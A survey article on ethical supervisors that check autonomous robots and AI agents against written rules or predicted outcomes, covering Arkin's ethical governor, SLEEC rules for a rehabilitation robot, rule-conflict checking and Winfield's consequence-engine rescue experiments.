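# Supervisory monitors that check autonomous and intelligent systems against ethical frameworks

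## What an ethical supervisor is and what it needs

An ethical supervisor, or supervisory monitor, is a component that checks what an autonomous system does, or is about to do, against a stated set of rules, values or principles. Depending on the result, it allows the action, blocks it, replaces it, refers the decision to a person, stops the system or records the event. Researchers have built supervisors for care robots, unmanned aircraft and the targeting software of autonomous weapons, and more recently for software agents that run on language models.

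The *governed system* is the robot, program or AI agent whose behaviour the supervisor checks. The *ethical framework* is the standard that the supervisor applies. The *verdict* is the supervisor's judgement, based on the framework and the facts of the situation, that an action or plan is acceptable, unacceptable or unclear. A *false alarm* is a verdict of unacceptable on an action that the framework allows. The *intervention* is whatever the supervisor does after the verdict.

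Distinguishing a supervisor's verdict from its intervention is useful because the same verdict can lead to very different interventions. *Designing for Caregiving* (2022), a paper on robots in senior living communities, describes a robot that takes requests outside a resident's prescribed care to the caregiver instead of granting or refusing them. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 machines with some ethics in their programming, makes a similar distinction. Some of those machines only judge a given action, by labeling it acceptable or unacceptable or by rating it on a scale, while others also choose the action.

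The IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, uses the term "autonomous and intelligent systems" where most people would say AI. *Ethically Aligned Design*, the IEEE Global Initiative's recommendations for designers and policymakers, calls "AI" too vague and means its principles to cover care robots and driverless cars as much as diagnosis programs and chatbots. It also calls for monitoring to ensure that running systems meet ethical objectives fixed in advance. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) defines an intelligent system as one that can communicate with its surroundings and reason about them, and an autonomous system as one that can, up to a point, operate and decide without supervision. On that definition, a supervisor is software that restores some of the missing supervision.

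### How information passes

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reviewed the systems that existed at the time and proposed a general layout for them. The governed system sends over the options it is considering. Each ethical feature, such as physical safety or privacy, has its own "evidential reasoner", which examines each option and expresses what it can find out as a logical statement or a number. An "ethical arbiter" takes these outputs, applies the framework and sends the result back to the governed system.

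The arbiter works on statements such as "option two reveals the patient's records to a visitor", never on raw sensor data, so engineers can test the ethical reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence. Dennis and Fisher leave several choices open, including whether the arbiter may request new options when all the existing ones are bad, and whether the evidence should include a degree of certainty, a severity and a list of the people affected.

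Their review also found that in nearly all the case studies, the evidence came from a very simple mechanism or the experimenters supplied it ready-made, and the research effort went into the reasoning that followed. This is a weakness because an arbiter can apply its framework correctly and still give the wrong verdict if a statement it received was false.

### Before, during and after

A supervisor can check an action before it happens, while it is under way, or afterwards from records. Checking beforehand can prevent harm altogether, but the governed system must make its planned actions available in a form the supervisor can read, as in Arkin's governor for autonomous weapons, which intercepts commands that involve lethal force. The supervisor must also rely on a description of the action, because the action has not happened yet.

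A check during operation uses the *trace*, the sequence of states and actions observed so far. Plain runtime verification checks the trace and reports problems, while *runtime enforcement* also changes the system's behaviour so that it meets a specification. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) applies enforcement to an assistive robot. A check afterwards comes too late to prevent the harm, but the trace is complete and there is time to study it. One proposal is an "ethical black box", a recorder that investigators could use to reconstruct a robot's decision after something has gone wrong.

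The time a supervisor has varies widely. Dennis and Fisher note that a robot that must step in to prevent an accident has fractions of a second, while a program that advises a committee has minutes. An ethical framework that suits the advisory program may be too slow for the robot.

Supervision differs from checking a design before deployment because it begins once the governed system is running. Model checking, one such design check, automatically tests whether every possible execution of the system meets a formal requirement. Engineers can also use it to check the supervisor itself.

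Many supervisors that work during operation follow a loop called MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over a shared knowledge base. De Sanctis and colleagues wrap such a loop around their robot. Their ethical framework consists of *SLEEC rules*, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements as conditions and responses. Each rule has a default response and may have *hedge clauses*, which begin with "unless" and replace the default when a further condition holds. Under one rule, when a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise, unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case it encourages the patient to finish.

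Suppose the patient stops after eight repetitions out of ten. In the loop's *monitor* step, the robot's camera counts eight. *Analyse* compares the count with the rule and finds that the hedge clause applies. *Plan* selects encouragement instead of the next exercise, and *execute* makes the robot speak. The knowledge base holds the rules, the expected count and now also a record that the robot has encouraged this patient once. The next pass uses this record to apply a further hedge clause, under which the robot stops encouraging the patient and asks, through its screen, how he or she is and what he or she would prefer.

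De Sanctis and colleagues keep the loop separate from the logic that adapts the robot's ordinary work, and staff can add or remove rules without rebuilding the robot. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the MAPE-K loop as traceable because each step leaves something to inspect. The paper turns to a different design for explanations that a layperson could follow. In that design, the program stores its beliefs, goals and chosen plans explicitly and can display them.

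### Three kinds of framework

A framework of duties and prohibitions consists of *obligations*, which require the governed system to take an action in given conditions, and *prohibitions*, which forbid one. The supervisor has to recognise the kind of action and whether the rule's conditions hold, but in the simplest case it need not predict anything. The IEEE Global Initiative's *Classical Ethics in A/IS*, a committee draft, explains how a machine can derive further rules from a small set of axioms. If the resulting system is decidable, it classifies every action as either allowed or not allowed. If it is consistent, no two rules contradict each other. However, many such systems assume a closed world, where anything not recorded as true counts as false. A drone with no record of a person in a field would treat the field as empty. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that every exception has to be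 written into the rule, which makes the rule extremely long.

Under a framework that values outcomes, the supervisor compares the options by the well-being each would produce and prefers the highest. The kind of action does not matter in itself. This approach requires far more information, because the supervisor must predict how each option would affect people, animals, things in the environment and the machine itself (the IEEE committee's list), and then value those effects on some scale. A consequence engine, which simulates each candidate action before the robot moves, is one way to get the predictions. Finding a scale is harder. Researchers count survivors in toy problems, but outside them, as Tolmeijer and colleagues observe, two reasonable measures of well-being can rank the same options differently, and it may be wrong to add up everyone's well-being at all, since the option with the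 best total can still be bad for a minority.

The third kind of framework contains several duties and weighs them against each other. It goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 described *prima facie* duties, each of which binds unless a weightier one overrides it. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), discuss a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. Respect for the patient's autonomy favours pouring it, but the duty to prevent harm may count against it. The supervisor needs a measure of how strongly each option satisfies or violates each duty, and a principle for comparing the results. In GenEth, a program by the same two researchers, options $A$ and $B$ each receive a score $s_i$ on every duty $i$, and the program works with the differences $d_i = s_i(A) - s_i(B)$. Inequalities divide the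 space of possible differences into regions, each with a preferred action. An action that is much worse for privacy might still be preferred if the alternative is slightly worse for safety. Dennis and Fisher mention a fairly simple case study that needed 13 regions. Particular facts can also settle a case. The Andersons say that a doctor's standing instruction to contact her about heavy drinking would be enough for the robot to call her instead of pouring the wine.

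Other ethical traditions fit a monitor badly. Virtue ethics evaluates character, and Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that an observer cannot identify a virtue from one action, or even a series of them, without knowing the reasons behind them. The monitor's trace of states and actions does not include those reasons.

### Avoiding wrongdoing and reasoning about ethics

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by the role ethics plays in them. An *ethical-impact agent* merely has ethical effects, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or security built into its design. Moor's examples are a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount, and an aircraft device that warns pilots when they are close to the ground. An *explicit ethical agent* processes ethical information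 about many situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* does so with consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

For supervisors, the important distinction is between implicit and explicit agents, which Moor describes as the difference between acting according to ethics and acting from ethics. A cash machine is an implicit agent because its designers thought about honesty and the machine does no ethical reasoning itself. A supervisor that applies a written framework to a new situation and derives a verdict is at least a modest explicit agent, even though the system it governs may have no ethics. The boundary is not sharp, though. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, had already conceded that in some cases the difference may be only one of degree, and it is not obvious that a supervisor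 with two fixed rules is a different kind of agent from the aircraft warning.

Moor thought that researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents, since full ones were out of reach and implicit ones were not enough. He thought the most serious objection was probably that machines lack common sense, and he expected them to do well enough only in limited settings. He also distinguished competence from permission, since a robot might be perfectly able to decide what someone should eat next, yet she could still be right to want to decide for herself.

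### A patient asks for food

De Sanctis and colleagues place their robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes, where it coaches exercise, reminds patients about meals and talks to the staff. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends heart rate, activity and glucose trends only to the robot.

Suppose one of these patients asks the robot for food outside mealtimes. The robot has a glucose reading and the patient's diet plan, and it can call a nurse.

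Four questions divide the people who work on supervisors, and even a request this small raises all of them.

Charisi and colleagues name three groups that could write the ethical framework: regulators and standards bodies, designers, and users. They suggest that designers may go beyond the regulations but not contradict them, and that users may add their own preferences. This doesn't settle which should take priority when a patient's preference conflicts with a clinic's rule.

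A supervisor can read a patient's glucose level much more easily than it can establish whether the patient understands and accepts a risk. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation, which works well for predicting collisions, could measure a threat to someone's autonomy.

Some designers put the ethical check in a separate module that the governed system cannot overrule, while others build ethics into the system's own planning or training. The most separate designs are proposed oversight programs, in which one AI system would monitor another.

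Most of the supervisors that Dennis and Fisher reviewed could only veto or rank what the governed system proposed. Dennis and Fisher think a supervisor should sometimes gather information before deciding whether to interfere. In their example, a home-support robot whose owner smokes would check whether the owner knew the dangers and, if so, let the owner smoke in peace from then on.

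## Checking each action against written rules

The most direct way to build a supervisor is to write the ethical framework as a list of rules and have a program check each action against them. The best argument for this approach is that people can examine and correct written rules. A nurse, a lawyer or a patient's daughter can read a rule and object to it, and an engineer can test it before a robot works with patients. If a rule is wrong, someone can change it without changing the others. When the supervisor blocks an action, it can also report which rule the action broke, so the person affected has something specific to dispute.

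Researchers on the *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* project at the US Naval Postgraduate School argue that commanders should give only orders that they themselves can understand and that the machine can carry out reliably, because commanders are legally responsible for what their unmanned vessels do. The researchers write each mission, such as a search for a sailor who has fallen overboard, in a format that both people and programs can read. Every goal in a mission ends in success, failure or an exception, and software checks the orders for contradictions and for goals that lead back to themselves.

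A specific written rule can be tested much more precisely than a general instruction such as "look after the user". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-care robot that must call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. In one imagined design, the engineers mistakenly let the robot put its current task first. A checking tool compares a model of this design with the rule and returns a sequence of events that breaks it. In that sequence, the robot is fetching ingredients when the person falls, takes three minutes to abandon them, and takes two more to call.

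Checking actions against written rules depends on people being able to tell what a rule means and what several rules mean together, which is harder than it looks.

### The ethical governor

In 2009, Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype supervisor for a simulated unmanned aircraft that could use lethal force. They called it the ethical governor, after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. Their governor sits between the software that chooses the aircraft's actions and the parts that carry them out.

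The governor first turns data into logical assertions. Sensor readings, the boundaries of the mission and outside intelligence become statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". The program works these out afresh for every action it receives, and then compares them with a set of constraints. Each constraint is a record, and the one that protects cultural property looks roughly like this:

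| Field | Content for cultural property |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition (the alternative is obligation) |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | No attacks close to cultural property |
| Full description | The protected buildings, including those for religion, art and science |
| Logical form | The target is identified AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

Another field assigns the constraint to a class, such as proportionality, and the class determines the order in which the program applies it. Only the logical form determines whether the constraint applies. The governor uses the descriptions to explain in English why it stopped an action. The "active" field lets staff switch a constraint on or off for each mission. The system keeps constraints from the laws of war in a permanent store, and the design requires two people's permission to change them. It keeps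 rules for a particular mission in a temporary store.

Before the check starts, a person must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the aircraft must have identified the target with enough certainty. If $F$ is the set of active prohibitions and $O$ the set of active obligations, the action then has to meet two conditions:

$$\text{every } c \in F \text{ is false} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{at least one } c \in O \text{ is true.}$$

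A constraint is true when its logical form matches the assertions. The governor suppresses an action if any prohibition is true or if no obligation is true.

The governor applies a proportionality test to any action that meets both conditions. It searches the available ways of carrying out the action, discards any that would break a prohibition, and looks for the one with the least expected harm to bystanders and buildings. A table lists the harm tolerable for a target of a given importance. If every option exceeds the limit, the governor suppresses the action. When a constraint has failed, it also reports which one, so that the planning software or a human commander can look for an alternative.

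In one demonstration, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where the mission permits attacks. The underlying software proposes an attack because Arkin and his colleagues had set it to propose one against every identified enemy. The assertions include that the target is identified and that it is near a cultural landmark, which together meet the conditions of the cultural-property prohibition. The governor therefore blocks the attack and reports the prohibition, without checking obligations or proportionality.

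In a second demonstration, no prohibition applied but an obligation did, so the outcome depended on the proportionality test. The governor rejected options that would have damaged a hospital or an apartment building. It accepted one that might still have killed the people in a nearby taxi, because that much harm was within the table's limit for a target of that importance. The values in the table and the figures behind the harm estimates were hypothetical. Both demonstrations used invented situations in a simulator. They show that the procedure runs as designed, but they don't measure how often it would reach the right answer, and they assume that the aircraft can tell soldiers from civilians.

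The governor blocks any action that its rules don't cover. This is a sensible default for lethal force, but it would prevent a care robot from doing even routine tasks, such as bringing a glass of water, unless a written rule required them.

### Rules with exceptions

De Sanctis and colleagues built a supervisor, SLEEC@run.time, for their rehabilitation robot. The robot does its ordinary work until the condition of a SLEEC rule holds, and the rule then determines what the robot must do.

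A rule may begin with a scope, such as mealtime, and the supervisor ignores the rule outside that scope. The default response comes next, followed by any "unless" clauses. A response can include a delay, like the minute's rest before the next exercise, or a deadline with a fallback. For instance, if a patient is asleep at mealtime, the robot has five minutes to try to wake the patient gently, and it alerts a nurse if it fails.

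The word "unless" causes the most trouble in this format. Suppose a robot should open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) argue that this doesn't forbid opening them when the user is undressed, though most people would read it that way. They follow the philosopher W. V. Quine in reading "A unless B" as only "if not B, then A". Their evidence is that a speaker could add, without contradiction, that if the user is undressed, it depends on how distressed he or she is. A bare "unless" therefore cancels a duty without replacing it, which is why each hedge clause in SLEEC@run.time also includes "in which case" and a new response.

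For a rule with a triggering condition $C_0$, a default response $O_0$ and two hedge clauses, Troquard and colleagues' translation comes to three statements:

$$C_0 \land \lnot C_1 \rightarrow O_0$$
$$C_0 \land C_1 \land \lnot C_2 \rightarrow O_1$$
$$C_0 \land C_1 \land C_2 \rightarrow O_2$$

The last clause takes precedence, but only if all the earlier ones also hold. This gives sensible results in the full curtains rule. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them.

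The exercise rule from the rehabilitation centre works less well. Its final clause suspends the session and alerts a nurse if the exercises have caused the patient a physical problem. The two clauses before it concern a patient who has done too few repetitions and a patient whom the robot has already encouraged. If a patient completes all ten repetitions but hurts a knee on the last one, the first hedge clause does not apply, so neither do the later ones, and the rule has the robot show the next exercise after a minute. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot could distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem before it interrupted the session, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary programming. That division is defensible, but a nurse who read the rule would probably think that the final clause covered anyone who got hurt.

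Under another reading, the robot would suspend the session and call the nurse about the knee. Calinescu and colleagues use a version of the language in which the response comes from the "outermost" clause whose condition holds, which appears to mean the last one, regardless of the clauses before it.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) raises a related problem with treating "unless" as a plain "or". Two people could approve the same sentence but expect the robot to behave differently. Let $p$ stand for opening the curtains, $q$ for the user being undressed and $r$ for the user being distressed. "Open the curtains unless the user is undressed, unless the user is distressed" could become $p \lor q \lor r$, which lets the robot leave the curtains closed if either exception holds. It could also become $(p \lor q) \land (p \lor r)$, which lets the robot leave them closed only if both exceptions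 hold.

### The request for food

One of the rehabilitation robot's rules covers the diabetic patient who asks for food outside mealtimes. By default, the robot explains why the patient can't eat at the moment. The rule has a single hedge clause, for a patient whose glucose is low, and in that case the robot gives a snack that the diet allows and informs the nurse. Written out in the same way:

$$\text{request} \land \lnot\text{mealtime} \land \lnot\text{low glucose} \rightarrow \text{explain}$$
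$$\text{request} \land \lnot\text{mealtime} \land \text{low glucose} \rightarrow \text{give snack} \land \text{inform nurse}$$

If the patient asks for something to eat at three in the afternoon, the supervisor has to convert the smartwatch's glucose reading into a yes or no before it can apply the rule. Someone must therefore have chosen a cut-off, just as De Sanctis and colleagues count a room as too warm from 26 degrees Celsius. If the glucose is normal, the first line applies and the patient gets an explanation but no food. If it is low, the second line applies and the robot must give the snack and tell the nurse. At a quarter to one, during lunch, the mealtime rules apply instead of these two lines.

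The rule links facts directly to an intervention without stating a verdict, and its writer has already made the ethical judgement. De Sanctis and colleagues record that judgement in notes beside the rule. According to the notes, the refusal prevents harm, supports the diet and gives the patient a reason, but somewhat compromises dignity and autonomy, while offering the snack respects both. The notes are for people who review the rules and are not used in the calculation.

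Anyone who dislikes the rule can see which part to object to. A patient might argue that an adult with normal glucose who still wants a biscuit after hearing the explanation is entitled to one. The rule has no clause for this, so a second request would get the same explanation as the first. Staff could add a clause, or decide that the diet comes first and defend the rule as it stands.

### From rules to a state machine

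To run the rules, De Sanctis and colleagues translate them into an abstract state machine, a formal model that changes state by applying updates of the form "if this condition holds, set these values". A rule with hedge clauses becomes a chain of "if" and "else if", so each rule produces at most one response at a time. At every step, the machine clears the previous obligations, evaluates all the rules in parallel and marks each capability the robot must use, such as showing an exercise or alerting a nurse. Another component turns the marked capabilities into tasks, which override the robot's existing plan once it reaches a state in which it can safely change course.

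They describe the supervisor's purpose using three regions of states. In the *ethics-respectful* region, no rule's condition holds. In the *ethics-critical* region, at least one does, but the robot can still act to return to the ethics-respectful region. In the *ethics-disregarding* region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it cannot return. The term "critical" overstates the seriousness of some of these situations, since a robot enters that region whenever a patient asks for food between meals.

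The first definition works only if the rules are complete. With no rules, no condition would ever hold, so any behaviour would count as respectful. De Sanctis and colleagues deal with this by placing a robot with missing rules in the ethics-disregarding region, along with one that has the right obligation but fails to carry it out. But the supervisor cannot detect a missing rule, because it checks only the conditions in its existing rules.

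Because the rules are evaluated in parallel, two of them can also require incompatible actions in the same step. The logic alone doesn't reveal such a conflict. Troquard and colleagues' translation represents the obligation to open the curtains and the obligation not to open them as two separate symbols, so a program could derive both without a contradiction. De Sanctis and colleagues therefore add *invariants*, statements that must be true in every state. For example, the robot must never have an obligation to open the door and an obligation to close it at the same time. Before deployment, engineers run the model on random inputs to look for states that break an invariant, which reveals only the conflicts that someone thought to write down. A separate check finds rules that can never apply.

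### What the tests measured

De Sanctis and colleagues tested their nine rules on 750 cases. Each case assigned random values to the conditions and listed the obligations that should follow. The supervisor produced the expected result in all 750.

The expected results came from the same rules, with "unless" read the same way. The test program also supplied the conditions directly, so the tests did not require a sensor to measure glucose or a microphone to pick up a request. The 750 cases therefore show that the software executes the rules correctly, but not whether the rules are right.

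The published rule for starting a training session illustrates the difference. It covers a patient who wants privacy in a room that is too warm. The robot asks for permission to keep the door open, "unless permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. Taken literally, this means the robot asks for permission only if it has already asked. This is probably a wording error, and the program may well implement the rule correctly. But a test that takes its expected answers from the rules would pass either way.

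The tests also measured speed across the 750 cases. The test program ran on a small wheeled robot with a cheap onboard computer, and the supervisor ran on a workstation connected to it by Wi-Fi. On average, 76.1 milliseconds passed between a change in conditions and the obligation reaching the robot, and the slowest case took 104 milliseconds, which is easily fast enough for this kind of conversation. The state machine took only 1.68 milliseconds on average, and the rest of the time went to handling data and passing it between components.

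To test larger rulesets, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial ones, with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each. The time the state machine needed grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. About half of the rulesets took less than 300 milliseconds. An artificial ruleset about the size of an existing 39-rule set for a car took 15 milliseconds.

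This growth is milder than the theory might suggest. Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The state machine has an easier problem because every condition already has a value when it runs, and it only needs to find the clause that applies.

A proof of concept also ran the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. The robot chose the correct response for the conditions it received, showing an exercise in one situation and asking the user how to proceed in another. The prototype did not yet implement delays or deadlines, so it omitted the minute's rest. The test shows that the parts work together for one rule on one robot, which is much weaker evidence than a trial in a working clinic would provide.

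### When rules conflict

Other researchers look for faults in the rules before any robot runs them. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) treats a ruleset $R$ as $L(R)$, the set of all traces that obey it, and uses a logic program to check what that set contains.

Some conflicts occur every time a rule applies. If one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and another forbids it to do so for 40, the robot can never satisfy both. People can usually spot such a pair, but conflicts that appear only in certain situations are much harder to see. Calinescu and colleagues give an example for their home-care robot. After a smoke alarm, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. After a fall it must also call, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call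 for four minutes. Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and a smoke alarm goes off one minute later. The smoke alarm rule requires a call within three minutes of the fall, but the fall rule forbids one for four.

Their repair cuts the ban from four minutes to one, so an alarm after the fall always leaves time for a call. But if the alarm comes first and the robot still hasn't called when it finds the person a minute and a half later, the one-minute ban outlasts the deadline. The repair therefore works only if the robot calls promptly after an alarm. It also creates an ethical problem, because once the minute is up, the rule no longer stops the robot from calling for help against a conscious person's wishes, even when there is no fire. Calinescu and colleagues also describe a guardrail that gives the fire rule priority while the robot is running, which deals with the emergency more directly.

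A set of rules can be free of conflicts and still prevent the robot from doing its job. Feng and colleagues call a ruleset over-restrictive for a desired behaviour $p$ if

$$L(R) \cap L(p) = \varnothing,$$

that is, if no permitted trace contains the behaviour. In their example, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. Each rule is harmless and the two are compatible. But if the designers want the robot to stay with the person for half an hour, they can't have it, because the robot has to leave after 25 minutes at the latest.

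The home-care robot's fall rule has a worse fault of this kind. An unconscious person can't agree to a call for help, so the rule forbids the robot to make one for the person who needs it most. Calinescu and colleagues fix the rule by applying the ban only when the person is responsive and does not agree. The robot then needs a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether anyone answers.

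The opposite fault is insufficiency. A ruleset is insufficient against an undesirable behaviour $c$ if

$$L(R) \cap L(c) \neq \varnothing,$$

so that the robot could obey every rule and still do the thing that people were worried about. Feng and colleagues give the example of a rule to open the curtains on request unless the user is underdressed, which fails to protect the user's privacy. The reason is the one that Troquard and colleagues found in the grammar. The clause removes the duty to open the curtains, but the robot remains free to open them.

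Such faults are common. Feng and colleagues count 62 issues among 233 rules written by ethicists, lawyers, psychologists, engineers and others in nine case studies. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, also report 233 rules, but 40 issues, from an experiment with an earlier version of their checking tool. On either count, there was at least one issue for every six rules.

Finding a conflict between rules doesn't show people how to fix it. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, asked two small groups of specialists in law, ethics and psychology to correct rulesets with deliberate faults. In one such conflict, one rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a fall, and another forbids the call during those two minutes if the emergency is minor. The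 checking program reports the conflict only as a sequence of events and clock ticks. Using that output, each group fixed only two of four rules in the 25 minutes allowed. With a language model to explain the output and suggest repairs, one group fixed all four in twelve and a half minutes and the other in 25. Two groups are too few to measure how much the model helps. But if specialists can't fix four short rules in 25 minutes from the program's output alone, a patient's family is unlikely to be able to read a ruleset and see what the robot will do.

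The checks for over-restriction and insufficiency also need people to state in advance what the robot should achieve and avoid, so they can't flag a concern that nobody has recorded. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's 1950 remark that no set of rules could describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They consider how to tell when a ruleset has enough exceptions an open problem, and they want the people involved to agree on a criterion for when to stop adding them.

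## Predicting the outcome of each action and judging it

Written rules cover only the situations their writers thought of. A supervisor that predicts outcomes can calculate that someone walking towards a hole is in danger without having a rule about holes. It uses a model of how people and objects move and a measure of how bad each result would be. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argue in *An architecture for ethical robots* that simulation spares designers an exhaustive analysis of hazards, because the robot models hazards as it encounters them.

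A supervisor that predicts outcomes can also treat inaction as one of the robot's choices. If someone is walking towards a flight of stairs, the supervisor can simulate a care robot standing still and give that option a bad score if the person would get hurt. A written obligation can also require a robot to help, as the rules about calling emergency support do, but only in the circumstances that the rule names.

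### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a supervisor of this kind, which they call a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, and the robot can work without it. Every half second, it goes through four steps:

1. It takes the current positions and headings of the robot and of anyone else it is tracking, and lists the robot's possible next actions.
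2. It simulates each action in turn, using a model of the robot and its surroundings in which the other parties carry on as they are.
3. It scores the predicted danger to each party, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fatal fall.
4. A separate piece of logic applies an ethical rule to the scores and passes the result to the controller, which selects an action.

Winfield and his colleagues illustrate the scoring with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole:

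| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

If $h(a)$ is the danger to the person from action $a$, the rule is:

$$\text{choose}\begin{cases}\text{an action that is safe for the robot} & \text{if } h(a) \text{ is the same for every } a,\\ \text{an action with the lowest } h(a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

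Here the danger to the person varies, so the second line applies and the robot turns right, into her path. A robot that considered only its own safety would have stood still or turned left.

The rule doesn't weigh damage to the robot against danger to the person, so reducing the person's danger from 10 to 9 would justify wrecking the robot. This is reasonable if the robot is cheap. The rule also doesn't cover two people in danger at once, a case Winfield and his colleagues later tested.

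### One robot to rescue, then two

The experiment used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A second e-puck stood in for the person. It could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole. An overhead tracking system supplied each robot's position, and a laptop ran the simulations.

The real engine considered about 30 actions instead of four, and each action was driving to a different point on a grid. To score that many, the researchers replaced the table with a function that gave better scores to points near the robot's goal. When the simulation predicted danger for another robot, a second, stronger function gave better scores to points near that robot.

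In the first trial, the robot was alone and steered around the hole every time. In the second, the stand-in headed straight for the hole. The robot left its route and drove into the stand-in's path. This triggered the stand-in's obstacle avoidance and turned it away, and the robot then resumed its journey. Winfield and colleagues report that this worked in all cases, but they don't say how many runs they made.

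The third trial added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield gives the results of the 33 runs on his blog:

| Stand-ins rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

The robot had time to save at least one of them. In the failed runs, it started towards one, turned towards the other almost immediately, and ran out of time to save either. Twice a second, the engine discards its old simulations and compares the options again, without storing its previous decision. When two rescues score almost equally, a small change in position can therefore reverse their ranking. The robot succeeded when chance differences in the robots' starting positions and times let the engine detect one danger before the other.

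The same lack of memory helped in the second trial. The engine assumes that a stand-in will continue in a straight line at a constant speed, which is never quite true, and new simulations correct the error as the robot gets closer. A supervisor therefore needs to keep updating its predictions without abandoning a rescue each time.

Winfield and his colleagues deliberately added no rule for choosing between the two, because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide such a rule. That is right about a rule that ranks people. But a rule to finish the rescue already under way would favour nobody in advance and would probably have prevented many of the 14 failures.

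Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports the same problem in a repeat of the e-puck experiment with NAO robots, which are small humanoids. In three of five trials, the robot, which he calls "pathologically indecisive", set off towards one stand-in and then changed course for the other.

### The Ethical Layer

The NAO experiments used a more general design, the Ethical Layer. The robot's controller proposes goals, tasks or movements. A simulation module predicts the result of each option using models of the controller, the person and the world, and an evaluation module gives each option a single score based on its prediction. The layer can force or forbid an option, or request new ones when all of them are bad. For example, if opening a door would hit someone on the other side, the layer could propose warning them first.

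In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) used the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction as the ethical framework for a test. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or to let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey people unless that conflicts with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. This order of priority is clear enough to test, though Vanderelst and Winfield give the laws no special status.

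The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and held two tables, one of which the researchers designated as dangerous. A second NAO robot played the person and could give spoken orders. About once a second, the layer used the direction of this robot's gaze to infer which table it was walking to. The layer then compared up to five destinations for the supervised robot: the two tables and three points along the other robot's predicted path.

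The 2016 version of the paper has the simpler scoring rule. For each party, if $d$ is the predicted final distance in metres from the dangerous table, safety is

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}.$$

This gives about 0.08 at the table itself, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. The value of an option is then

$$q_{\text{total}}=\begin{cases} q_{\text{robot}}+q_{\text{person}} & \text{if there is no order and } q_{\text{person}}>0.75,\\ q_{\text{person}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

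The robot's own safety counts only when the person is safe and has given no order. The layer intervenes if the scores of the best and worst options differ by more than 0.2, and otherwise leaves the robot's current goal alone. The 2017 version instead adds points for obeying an order and subtracts them for disobeying, but ignores the order when the person is in danger.

The four experiments tested the priorities in turn:

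| Experiment | Person's stand-in | Order | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stays still | None | Gave up its dangerous destination for the safe one |
| Obedience | Stays still | Go to the dangerous table | Went there |
| Human safety | Walks towards danger | None | Blocked the way, then continued to its own goal |
| Safety against obedience | Walks towards danger | Go to the safe table | Blocked the way first, then obeyed |

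In the second experiment, the person was equally safe whatever the robot did, so every option had the same value and there was no reason for the layer to override the order. In the fourth, blocking the way made the person much safer, so the layer delayed the order. The published plots show five trials per experiment, all run with the same code. The robot could walk more than twice as fast as the stand-in, which made interception easier than it would be with a healthy adult.

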